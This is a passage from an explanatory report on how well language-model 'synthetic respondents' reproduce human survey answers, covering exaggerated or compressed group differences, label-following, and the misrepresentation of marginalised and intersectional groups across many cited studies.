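The gap between the highest and lowest topline ranged from 6 points, on increasing border patrols, to 20, on allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Support for that abortion position was 21% under one order and 41% under another. The gap was more than 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. These gaps compare the extremes of 100 runs, and some of the variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. Most orders gave fairly similar toplines, with standard deviations between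 1.3 and 4 points. Still, a researcher who tried a few orders and kept the one closest to a published poll could get a better match without making the results for any group more accurate.

The amount of detail in the persona also matters. When Li and colleagues added religion to the personas, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion switched to a more restrictive one, which made the total less accurate. In the human survey, about half of the respondents would always allow abortion, and fewer than a quarter chose the answer GPT-4 switched to.

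Li and colleagues then tested the model on one group, women, at both levels of detail. They measured the chance that a synthetic answer and a human answer from that group would agree. This was about 0.5 when the personas specified only sex, but about 0.35 when they combined personas that also specified race, education and religion. A human survey would give the same result both ways.

Over all 395 combinations of the four traits, weighted by size, GPT-4 scored 0.49 on abortion, higher than the 0.44 that a perfect copy of the human answers would have scored. A model can beat a perfect copy by giving everyone in a group that group's most common answer, which would score 0.56. Researchers who use such a score to choose between models may therefore choose the one that leaves out the most dissent.

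On a question about unauthorized immigrants, the totals changed less from one level of detail to the next. Li and colleagues suspect that this is only because the models gave nearly every group the same answer. GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of their probability on a single option in almost all of the 395 groups. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used token probabilities, which tend to understate disagreement. Among the human respondents, about 30% of the groups were that united, and even this is probably too high, because the groups averaged 16 members and a group with one member is always unanimous.

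## Do models exaggerate the differences between groups or erase them?

The errors described so far go in both directions. Pew's digital twins exaggerated demographic differences, while Verasight's synthetic Democrats and Republicans were too much alike. Studies from 2026 that compared groups across many questions also disagree. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration in American data and in data from 63 countries. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models shrink most real differences and reverse some of them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that one model's answers barely changed when the prompt described an entirely different group.

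The overall national result can't show whether a model has understated or exaggerated the differences between groups. Widening those differences would help if the model had understated them, but would make the error worse if it had exaggerated them.

### Exaggeration in two large surveys

Chen and colleagues took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The human data came from 14,704 respondents to the first survey and 91,774 to the second. Two Claude models and two Llama models imitated about 100 of these respondents per question. The American personas listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and the international ones listed age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. The models answered in two formats, either choosing one option or stating probabilities for the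 options.

The main measure is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The share of variation explained by group membership is 0% when every group has the same average answer, and 100% when groups differ and everyone within a group agrees. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Among real people, the share with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views also explained about 10% of the real variation, and 60 to 69% of the simulated variation, in answers about whether men should work outside the home while women look after the family.

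The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups. Depending on the model, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 1.3 to 4.1 times its real size in the American data and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the international data. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while synthetic respondents differed by 74 points.

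Part of the typical inflation may be noise. The human gaps come from thousands of people, while the models' gaps come from about 100 per question, divided among several groups. In groups that small, chance moves some results up and others down, which widens the gap between the highest and the lowest. If seven groups of 14 people came from populations that were all split 50–50, that gap would average roughly 35 points. Noise also raises the share explained, to about 6% for seven groups and 100 answers unrelated to group. The median excess over the human share was between 3 and 14 points in nearly every combination of model, survey and format, so noise could matter in those cases. It can't explain a share of 67% or the 74-point gap, which has a confidence interval of 60 to 86 points.

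### Compression in two American surveys

Like Pew, Wang and colleagues built synthetic respondents from real people's records. The records came from 1,000 respondents to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans in a 2023 international survey on national identity. Each prompt contained eight of the person's answers to other questions and, in the main condition, 15 demographic details, including income, religion and ethnicity but not party or ideology. They gave both surveys to 11 open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines, and only the Pew questions to three commercial models. They took the open-weight models' answers from token probabilities.

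The comparison covers 2,549 differences between pairs of groups, each at least 5 points and statistically distinguishable from zero in the human data. When the prompt included the demographic details, the median model reproduced 42% of the differences in the Pew survey. In both surveys, the typical synthetic difference was only about a fifth as large as the real one. About one in nine of the differences the models showed were in the wrong direction.

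A conventional statistical model did much better with the same information. It was trained on other respondents' answers to the same question, and it reproduced 82% of the Pew differences at about three quarters of their size, so the prompts contained enough information to recover most differences. But this method requires human answers to the question being studied, so a researcher could not use it for a new question.

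Wang and colleagues then divided the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should do. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes, while the statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%. In the human survey, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to think that economic inequality should not be on the federal government's priority list. In seven of the eleven models, the two groups were within 5 points of each other. Catholics in the human survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. The division into circumstances and attitudes was exploratory, but the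 difference in how well the models reproduced the two is large.

The open-weight models' toplines were also inaccurate. With only earlier answers in the prompt, they differed from the human ones by 22 to 51 points in total variation distance. The experiment still shows that a topline is a poor guide to differences between groups. Adding demographic details raised the share of Pew differences that the median model reproduced from 23% to 42%, but reduced its topline error by less than a point.

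### The regrouping test

Researchers often check a synthetic sample by seeing whether known differences between groups reappear in it. Wang and colleagues asked whether such differences come from the demographic label in the prompt or from the individual's earlier answers included with it.

They shuffled the demographic profiles, so that each prompt combined one person's eight earlier answers with a randomly chosen person's demographics. Then they grouped the simulated answers both by the profile shown in the prompt and by the real demographics of the person who had given the eight answers. Real group differences should appear in the first grouping if a model relied mainly on the profile, and in the second if it relied mainly on the earlier answers.

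| Prompt and sorting | Real differences reproduced, Pew survey | Real differences reproduced, national identity survey |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled profile, sorted by the profile shown | 36% | 25% |
| Shuffled profile, sorted by the individual's real attributes | 12% | 12% |
| No profile in the prompt, sorted by the shuffled profiles | about 1% | about 1% |

For example, real people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the difference was 51 points when Wang and colleagues grouped the simulated answers by the incomes shown in the prompts, but 2 points when they grouped the same answers by people's actual incomes.

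This is label-following, which means answering more from the demographic label than from the individual described. Some of it is reasonable, since income does predict who owns stocks. The statistical model also followed the shuffled labels, but it made more use of the individuals. When they were sorted by their real attributes, it reproduced 27% of the differences in one survey and 15% in the national identity survey. The median language model reproduced 12% in both, so the statistical model's advantage was small in the national identity survey.

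The shuffled prompts also describe people who do not exist, some of whose answers may fit badly with their new demographics. Even so, when answers were sorted by the assigned profile, models given somebody else's profile still reproduced 80% of the group differences they had reproduced with the correct profiles in the Pew survey, and 57% in the other survey. A synthetic sample can therefore pass a test of known group differences, which is harder than matching the topline, while making little use of information about the individuals it is supposed to represent. An ordinary persona prompt contains only demographics, so the model has only those labels to follow.

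### When changing the whole identity changes almost nothing

Robbani compared Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, with Pew data for 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani replaced one group's identity in the prompt with another's and measured how much closer the predicted answers moved to the new group's real ones. The improvement averaged less than 2% of the model's total prediction error, and 3.9% in a version trained to follow instructions. In one example, changing the persona moved the answer by only 1.7 points, although the real gap between the two age groups was 11 points.

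The 2% figure is a net improvement, so changes in the wrong direction offset changes in the right one. A model that reacted strongly to identity, but in the wrong direction as often as the right one, would also score close to zero. Robbani's other results suggest that Mistral's reactions were both small and inaccurate. In two of the three kinds of group tested, the prediction for a group was no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's.

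The model's internal activity contained more information about groups than its answers did. Robbani measured how much this activity differed between each pair of groups and compared that with how much the groups' answers to Pew's questions differed. At the best locations in the model, the correlation reached 0.63 after a correction for having searched many locations. A simple statistical model using activity from one of these locations predicted the survey results 21 to 31% more accurately than the language model's own answers did, but averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate.

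It is unclear how far this extends to other models. Wang and colleagues included a later version of Mistral 7B. Its typical group difference was 4% of the real size in the Pew survey and 15% in the national identity survey, among the lowest figures for the eleven open-weight models. The highest was 85%, for Gemma 4 31B in the Pew survey. Giving nearly the same answers regardless of identity therefore looks like a weakness of some small models, while understating group differences to a lesser degree is much more common.

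### Can the topic, the prompt or the model explain the disagreement?

A difference in topic doesn't explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found the worst compression on attitudes, but Chen and colleagues found exaggeration when asking almost entirely about attitudes.

Political information in the personas is a more plausible explanation for the conflicting results. Chen and colleagues included political views and party in their American personas, and several of the most inflated differences were between political groups. Wang and colleagues included neither. But the international personas also lacked political information, and their differences by country and education were still too large. The profiles in Verasight's 2026 experiment included party and ideology, yet the parties came out too similar, partly because of errors in those predicted profiles.

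Earlier answers in the prompt might also explain the compression, by diluting the effect of demographics. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing those answers for seven models. With only demographics left, the median model reproduced 40% of the Pew differences, almost the same as the 42% with eight earlier answers. Most real differences were still missing or reversed, so removing the answers did not turn compression into general exaggeration. Pew's own twins exaggerated differences even though their prompts also included earlier answers.

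Model size affects how strongly answers depend on demographics. In all five families that Wang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model's typical group difference was closer to the real size. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the larger ones exaggerated group differences more when they had to choose a single option. Larger models drew stronger distinctions between groups in both studies, but those distinctions were too weak in the first and too strong in the second. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which appeared to exaggerate differences in one and compress them in the other, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

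### How one rule can both widen and erase gaps

The response format has a more interesting effect. Suppose that a model gives every member of a group that group's most common answer. The following figures are invented:

| Two groups compared | Human support | Human gap | Synthetic support | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities on opposite sides | 55% and 45% | 10 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
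| Majorities on the same side | 90% and 60% | 30 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

The same rule turns a small disagreement into total opposition and makes a large one disappear. Real models are less extreme, but making them choose a single option pushes their results in this direction. Using the probabilities they assign to each option can record a 55% majority as 55%. Wang and colleagues suggest that drawing one answer per respondent, as Pew did, could enlarge the small differences in their results.

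The response format only partly explains whether models exaggerate or erase differences between groups. Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when the models stated probabilities. Switching to that format lowered the typical excess for Llama 3.3 70B in the international data from 14 points to 5, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the American data from 8 to 10. Claude Haiku 5.5 also stated probabilities in the study by Wang and colleagues, but most of the real differences were missing from its answers.

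The two studies also count different comparisons. Wang and colleagues include only differences that exist among real people, so their measure doesn't penalize a model for showing a division where none exists. Chen and colleagues include questions on which real groups barely differ. In the international data, 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was 10 points or less. A model that understated real differences and added false ones could therefore appear to compress differences in the first study and exaggerate them in the second.

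### Groups can look more divided without moving apart

The share of variation in answers that group membership explains depends on both the distance between groups and how much members of the same group differ from one another. If members of the same group differ less, that share rises, even if the groups are no further apart.

Take two groups of equal size whose average answers are +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 1 within each group. Both averages are 0.1 from the overall average of 0, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The share explained is

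0.01 / (0.01 + 1) = 1.0%.

Now cut the standard deviation within each group to 24% of its original size and leave the averages alone. The variance within groups falls to 0.24² = 0.0576, and the share explained becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0576) = 14.8%.

The groups are no further apart, yet membership appears to matter 15 times as much. Changing the gap as well gives a stranger result:

| Simulated answers | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within groups | Share explained |
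|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human answers | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Same gap, less spread | 0.2 | 0.24 | 14.8% |
| Half the gap, less spread | 0.1 | 0.24 | 4.2% |
| Twice the gap, same spread | 0.4 | 1 | 3.8% |

A model that halves the real gap between groups can score as more stereotyped than one that doubles it. The same answers could therefore lead Chen and colleagues to report that models exaggerate group differences and Wang and colleagues to report that models shrink them.

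The 24% in the example is realistic. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers for Singapore kept 24% of the real standard deviation when the model received a few questions at a time, and 23% when it received all of them at once. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on all 27 questions. On seven ethical questions, including those on theft, bribery and terrorism, almost every synthetic respondent said that the act was never justifiable, while some real Singaporeans disagreed. Answers on homosexuality came closest to the human spread, with 66 to 70% of the real standard deviation. These figures describe the whole sample, including differences between groups, so the spread within groups can't be any larger.

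The exaggeration also comes from wider gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues measured the gaps directly and found that they had grown. If the gaps had stayed the same, the standard deviation within groups would have to fall to about 9% of its real size for the share of variance explained to rise from 1.5% to 67%.

*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two effects. The study built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including 21 personal values, and two models answered 15 attitude questions as these personas. The study divided the variation in answers into the part the persona predicts and the part it doesn't, and measured both against the total variation among the real respondents.

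| Variation in answers (human total = 1) | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predicted by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Differences between personas grew, and differences among people with similar personas shrank. The typical distance between personas, which scales with the square root of the variance, grew to about 1.8 times the human distance for Gemini and 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini. Gemini therefore exaggerated the differences between personas more, while GPT-5-mini lost more of the spread among people with similar personas. Comparing only the share of variance explained by personas, 73% for GPT-5-mini and 70% for Gemini, would hide this and make GPT-5-mini look slightly worse.

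A model can exaggerate some differences between groups and understate others within a single survey, so its average across many attributes reveals little about a particular group or question. In GPT-5-mini's answers, personal values accounted for almost five times as much variation as among real people, but country accounted for about 40% less. The errors also depended on the question. Both models' answers differed far too much between personas on whether children should learn obedience, but too little on interest in politics. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas, compared with 33% of the real respondents.

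### What causes these distortions?

The firmest evidence is that both models in the European study relied heavily on a value included in the persona when it was close in meaning to the question. Belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the persona predicted in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14% among real people, for whom country mattered most.

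An experiment with 1,000 of the personas supports this explanation. For each question, it withheld the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. Without them, the variation predicted by the persona fell by about half, and the average share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

This could help explain why Wang and colleagues found compression. Their profiles listed income, which is closely related to savings and investments, but not ideology, which is closely related to views about government. Nobody has tested this explanation across the studies, and it doesn't cover every case. Education level produced the 74-point gap on the question about government responsibility, even though the two are not obviously close in meaning.

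Chen and colleagues propose that models turn a profile into a stereotyped typical response. This would explain why simulated answers vary less than people's, because everyone with the same profile would get roughly the same answer. Repeating the question restores little of the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained. The proposal fits the pattern well, but it describes the answers more than it explains how a model produces them.

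Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, is a commonly suspected cause. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research in which training on human feedback made a model's output less varied, and describes this as a plausible cause of the lost spread, though the link has not been established. Robbani's results suggest that instruction tuning is not the only cause, since the untuned Mistral model already gave nearly the same answers for different groups, and the tuned version's answers varied slightly more by group. Further training on human behavior did not solve the problem. Robbani compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained to simulate people, and the accuracy of their answers differed by no more than 0.03. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers would need to measure the gaps between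 groups and the spread within them in the same model before and after tuning.

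## Which marginalised groups are misrepresented, and how?

Language models simulate survey answers less accurately for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for better-off people, and less accurately for racial and ethnic minorities than for the majority. Ratto (2026) found this in *When LLMs Speak for Groups* by comparing three leading models' answers with ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

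Giving every group the survey's average answer would also have matched the human group figures more closely, on average, than the models did. This method erases the differences between groups that persona prompts are meant to supply. It requires a human topline, but anyone who validates a simulation against a published topline already has one.

Part of the gap for minorities may be noise, since surveys usually include fewer of them. Noise can't easily explain the results for education and income, because most national surveys include many people with little education or money.

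Ratto found that the models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differ most. On some questions they erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services. An agency that used such a sample to find out who has trouble getting a service would see no difference between groups.

Some studies use "marginalised" for groups with fewer resources, as Ratto does, and others use it for groups with a history of exclusion. Neither definition implies that a group is small. Women are about half the population in most countries, and low-income people were 44% of the sample in a Chinese study described below. Results exist mostly for groups that surveys routinely record, such as those defined by sex, age, education, race and income. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of research on how well language models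 represent demographic groups, found that fewer than half of the papers that specified their categories included marginalised groups.

### Race

Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, found that GPT-4 underestimated how concerned Black Americans were about global warming. They had given the model people's demographics and other characteristics, and it predicted those people's beliefs and attitudes with 53% to 91% accuracy, depending on the question. Smith and Morris and colleagues later reported large errors for Black adults with newer models. In Robbani's tests of Mistral 7B, race was the weakest kind of attribute and the most sensitive to prompt wording.

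In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) compared simulated answers with 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. They used total variation distance to measure how far each group's survey answers were from those of the whole public, and did the same for the simulated answers.

| Attribute | Average distance from the public, human | Average distance from the public, GPT-4o mini |
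|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |

Religion and race made the most difference to real people's answers. GPT-4o mini kept those effects about the same size but nearly doubled the effects of party and gender, so race made barely more difference than gender in the simulated answers. The average effect of race was about right, but it hides large errors. On a question about worry over jobs, Hispanic respondents' answers differed from the public's by 0.23, while the model gave Hispanic personas exactly the same answers as it gave for an average American.

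Not every study finds that models simulate minorities least accurately. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models on 100 Pew questions, using personas that specified race and gender. For the best model, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers (lower is closer) was 0.12 for Black women and men, 0.15 for white women and 0.16 for white men. For random answers, it was 0.25.

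However, a low distance does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a group's opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models the questions from a US Census Bureau survey. When the researchers randomized the order of the answer options, the models tended to choose each option about equally often, so they appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Suppose one group splits 55–45 on a question and another splits 80–20. A model that always splits 50–50 is 5 points off for the first group and 30 points off for the second, even though its answers do not depend on the group. A similar effect could have produced the ranking that Lutz and colleagues found.

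### Religion

*SimBench* is a collection of 20 datasets for testing how well models predict the answers of whole groups. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, scored each prediction as

100 × (1 − distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers),

using total variation distance and, for the denominator, its average over the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores about 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

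They then took questions from five large surveys and compared a model's score for the whole population with its score for a specific group on the same question. Scores fell for every kind of group:

| What the prompt specified | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
| Party or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
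| Employment | −3.0 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Marital status | −1.8 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These changes are smaller than they may look. If an even split were 0.30 from the human answers on average, a loss of 9.9 points would mean that an additional 3% or so of the simulated answers were in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues regard the losses as an upper bound because they chose questions on which groups differ most.

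The result for religiosity describes a kind of attribute rather than a marginalised group, since it combines devout people with people who never pray, and members of majority faiths with members of minority ones. It still shows that checks by age and gender, which are common because every survey records them, test models on the attributes where the models do best. The ten categories do not include race.

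### Low incomes and no degree

In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 people from a large online survey of political attitudes in China. One question, meant to measure views on capitalism, asked whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows how often the simulated answer matched the real person's.

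| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11% | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 57% | 42% |

Guessing at random among the four answers would be right 25% of the time. Three of the models did much worse than that for people with low incomes, so they consistently attributed the wrong opinion to this group, which uncertainty alone would not explain.

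Qwen2.5 appears to be the exception, and a researcher who compared accuracy by income would probably choose it as the fairest model. But it gave the same answer for 99.89% of the low-income personas (877 of 878), whatever their age, gender or education. It also gave a single answer for 96% of the people without a college degree. Its 55% accuracy for low-income people therefore shows little more than that about 55% of them held the opinion it gave to almost all of them, and the opinions of the other 45% are almost absent from the simulated answers.

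The human benchmark may not represent the views of China's poor, because its answers come mostly from educated internet users. Only 338 of the 2,000 people had no college degree, although most adults in China have none, so at least 540 of the 878 people with low incomes had a degree. The study still shows how models treat the label "low income".

### Gender identity

Lutz and colleagues also had the models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. They counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (white people for race, men for gender). They also measured how much the texts for each group differed from one another.

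Nonbinary personas generally had the most marked words and the least varied texts. Their typical words included "identity", "gender" and "pronouns", as if gender were the main fact about them. The models also portrayed Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas poorly. Although every prompt was in English, the models switched to another language in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

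This part of the study had no human texts for comparison. Lutz and colleagues assume that race and gender alone should not make people's self-descriptions distinguishable, and they cite research in support. But some nonbinary people mention their gender when they describe themselves, so the word counts can't measure how much the models exaggerate this tendency. Presenting the persona's attributes as answers in an interview, or hinting at them through a title and surname, reduced the stereotyping.

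### Answering as outsiders imagine a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that two errors follow from how developers train language models. First, a model told to answer as a blind person, for example, will draw on what outsiders say about blind people as well as on what blind people say themselves. This happens because writers seldom state their race or disability, so a text that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. Second, a model favors a group's typical answer over its less common ones, because it learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text.

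To test the first claim, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used six measures to compare models' answers with those of real group members and of outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same open-ended questions using personas. The questions included what it is like to be a woman in American society today and what the person thinks about immigration.

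Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question about living with that identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of these for people with impaired vision and in 16 for nonbinary people. On the two questions to which identity was relevant, including one about immigration, the counts were 27 and 32 out of 48, respectively. When answering about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might expect blindness to shape someone's views on immigration in this way, but the remark contains no opinion on the policy.

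The highest count, 23 out of 24, was for white people, who are not a marginalised group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that white Americans rarely remark on their own race, so text that mentions whiteness often comes from others. If so, models should misrepresent any group that outsiders write about more than its members do, disadvantaged or not. The researchers found no such effect on a third type of task, judging whether messages were offensive. The models date from 2023, so the counts may not apply to current ones, but the explanation covers any model trained on online text without information about who wrote it.

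To explain why this misrepresentation is a harm and not just an error, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point to the long history of other people speaking for disabled people. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to learn about blindness instead of asking blind people. On this view, replacing members of a group with an outsider's version of them takes away their authority over their own experience. Flattening does a related harm, because marginalised groups have often had to contend with one-dimensional portrayals. Both harms can occur even when the final percentage is right, so a more accurate topline would not remove them.

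A critic could reply that ordinary pollsters also speak for people, and that simulating a group may be better than leaving it out. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson partly agree. They see a case for synthetic answers in pilot studies, where real participants would be too expensive, or where the questions could distress them. Their objection is strongest when a simulation replaces people who could have been asked.

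*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (2026) compared five open-source models with 193 human annotators on stereotypes about 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the annotators did.

The evidence for flattening is less consistent. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers varied more within groups than real ones, the opposite of what most of the earlier studies found. This may be partly because they had models divide 1,000 hypothetical respondents among the options, which makes it easy to give every option a share.

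### People who belong to several groups at once

Intersectional groups are those defined by several attributes, such as Black women or young Republicans. The ability to simulate them is a major selling point of silicon sampling. One Pew survey contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a model can simulate a thousand for very little money.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether eight models use all the attributes in a persona. In Pew's surveys, opinion in groups defined by several attributes was close to the public average plus the separate difference for each attribute. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the public supports a policy, and that support is 10 points higher among Black adults and 20 points lower among Republicans. Support among Black Republicans should then be about 50 + 10 − 20 = 40%. A model would put it near 60% if it ignored party, or near 30% if it ignored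 race.

The models' figures for single attributes were already wrong, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared patterns of errors instead. A model makes one pattern of errors for Black personas and another for Republican ones. Its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two patterns if it uses both attributes, or only one of the patterns if it uses only that attribute.

A single attribute matched better in 75 to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. Noise affects these percentages, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases with a known answer. When both attributes fully counted, a single one still matched better 40.3% of the time, and when only one counted, it did so 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini's figure was 78.4%, which puts it

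(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

of the way from using both attributes to using just one. A third attribute added almost nothing. Newer models did no better on this test. The figure was 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, although GPT-5.5's answers were over a third more accurate than GPT-4o mini's.

The models often kept a different attribute from the one that mattered most to real people. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence warranted and religion 5 points less often, but gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, Jewish and atheist identities 19 to 23 points too rarely, and "white" 16 points too often. A model simulating a Jewish woman would therefore tend to answer as a woman, with little sign that she is Jewish. In the two open-weight model families that could be examined both before and after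 instruction tuning, most of the neglect of race and religion was already present before tuning.

At present, ignoring an attribute reduces accuracy only a little, because the models' figures for single groups are already so far off. Estimates made by adding up the real figures for single groups were an average distance of 0.062 from the real figures for combined groups, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o mini's simulations. A pollster with survey results for Black adults and for Republicans can therefore estimate the views of Black Republicans much better by adding up those results than by simulating them with that model.

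Rare combinations of traits were no harder to simulate than common ones. Their measured errors were larger only because the human figures for them were noisier. For Republican atheists, noise accounted for 0.099 of the measured error of 0.277. This is another reason to doubt the claim by Shor and colleagues that accuracy falls for groups such as Black Republicans.

### Do the errors follow a social pattern?

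Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, argue that critics are right to distrust synthetic respondents, but probably for the wrong reasons. They found that the models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied too little, but that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. A model might be closest to one group on happiness and to a quite different group on trust. They call this machine bias, as opposed to a social bias, which would consistently favor the same people.

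The original study used World Values Survey data on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reproduced its results and added newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. For every pair of groups, they measured how far apart the groups' answers were, once among real people and once in the simulation, and correlated the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same pairs were relatively far apart in both. The median correlation was about 0.06, even though the median accuracy score for individual groups was 0.83. Simulated answers can therefore be fairly close to each group's real answers while showing almost nothing about which groups disagree most. Each group was defined by a combination of seven attributes, so many groups were probably small, and the resulting noise in the human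 answers would lower the correlation somewhat.

Ratto, who also co-wrote *Population Fidelity*, found larger errors for disadvantaged groups. This is compatible with random bias, because errors can change direction unpredictably and still be larger for some groups. Suppose that a model's figure for one group is 10 points too high on one question and 10 points too low on the next, while its figure for another group is off by 3 points each way. The errors average zero for both groups, so neither has a consistent bias, but the first group's errors are more than three times as large. *Machine Bias* also could not have detected a consistent error about race or income, because its groups differ only by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

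The pattern depends on the model, and this is clearest for political groups. Qi and colleagues also simulated Americans' answers to a three-option question about abortion, using personas that included party and ideology. The table again shows how often the synthetic answer matched the real person's.

| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 33% |
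| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 60% |

Two models simulated Democrats much better than Republicans, and two did the reverse. These results, along with the large errors for Republicans in Pew's study and in the one by Shor and colleagues, show that models don't simply simulate powerful groups well and everyone else badly. Disadvantage seems to raise the average error, but a researcher can't predict from a group's social position how a particular model will misrepresent it on a particular question.

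### Groups that hardly anyone has tested

Some of the groups most likely to be stereotyped have no survey figures to check simulated answers against. OpinionQA has no category for nonbinary or Middle Eastern people, so Lutz and colleagues had to leave both out of their survey test, even though these were among the most stereotyped personas in the free-text test. The evidence on disability above comes from open-ended answers rather than polls. Hu and colleagues varied only one attribute at a time because even their surveys, among the largest available, had too few people in combined groups.

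By the usual formula, a survey needs about 384 respondents for a margin of error of 5 points. To include that many members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 38,400 people. The largest of the 15 Pew surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used had 10,221 respondents. It would include about 100 members of such a group, which gives a margin of about 10 points. When they randomly split groups of real respondents defined by three attributes into halves, the halves differed by an average of 0.147, so even a perfect simulation would have looked inaccurate.

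Pollsters can recruit extra members of a small group or combine several surveys, but this adds the expense that silicon sampling is supposed to avoid. Neither method helps with people whom household surveys seldom or never reach, such as those who are homeless or in prison. A model will still produce answers when prompted to respond as one of these people.

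## What happens when the survey question is sensitive?

A survey question is sensitive if a truthful answer could bring shame, disapproval or risk to the person giving it. Questions about drug use, abortion and prejudice are common examples. Sensitivity also depends on who is answering and who might find out. For example, which view of gay marriage is awkward to admit may depend on where a person works.

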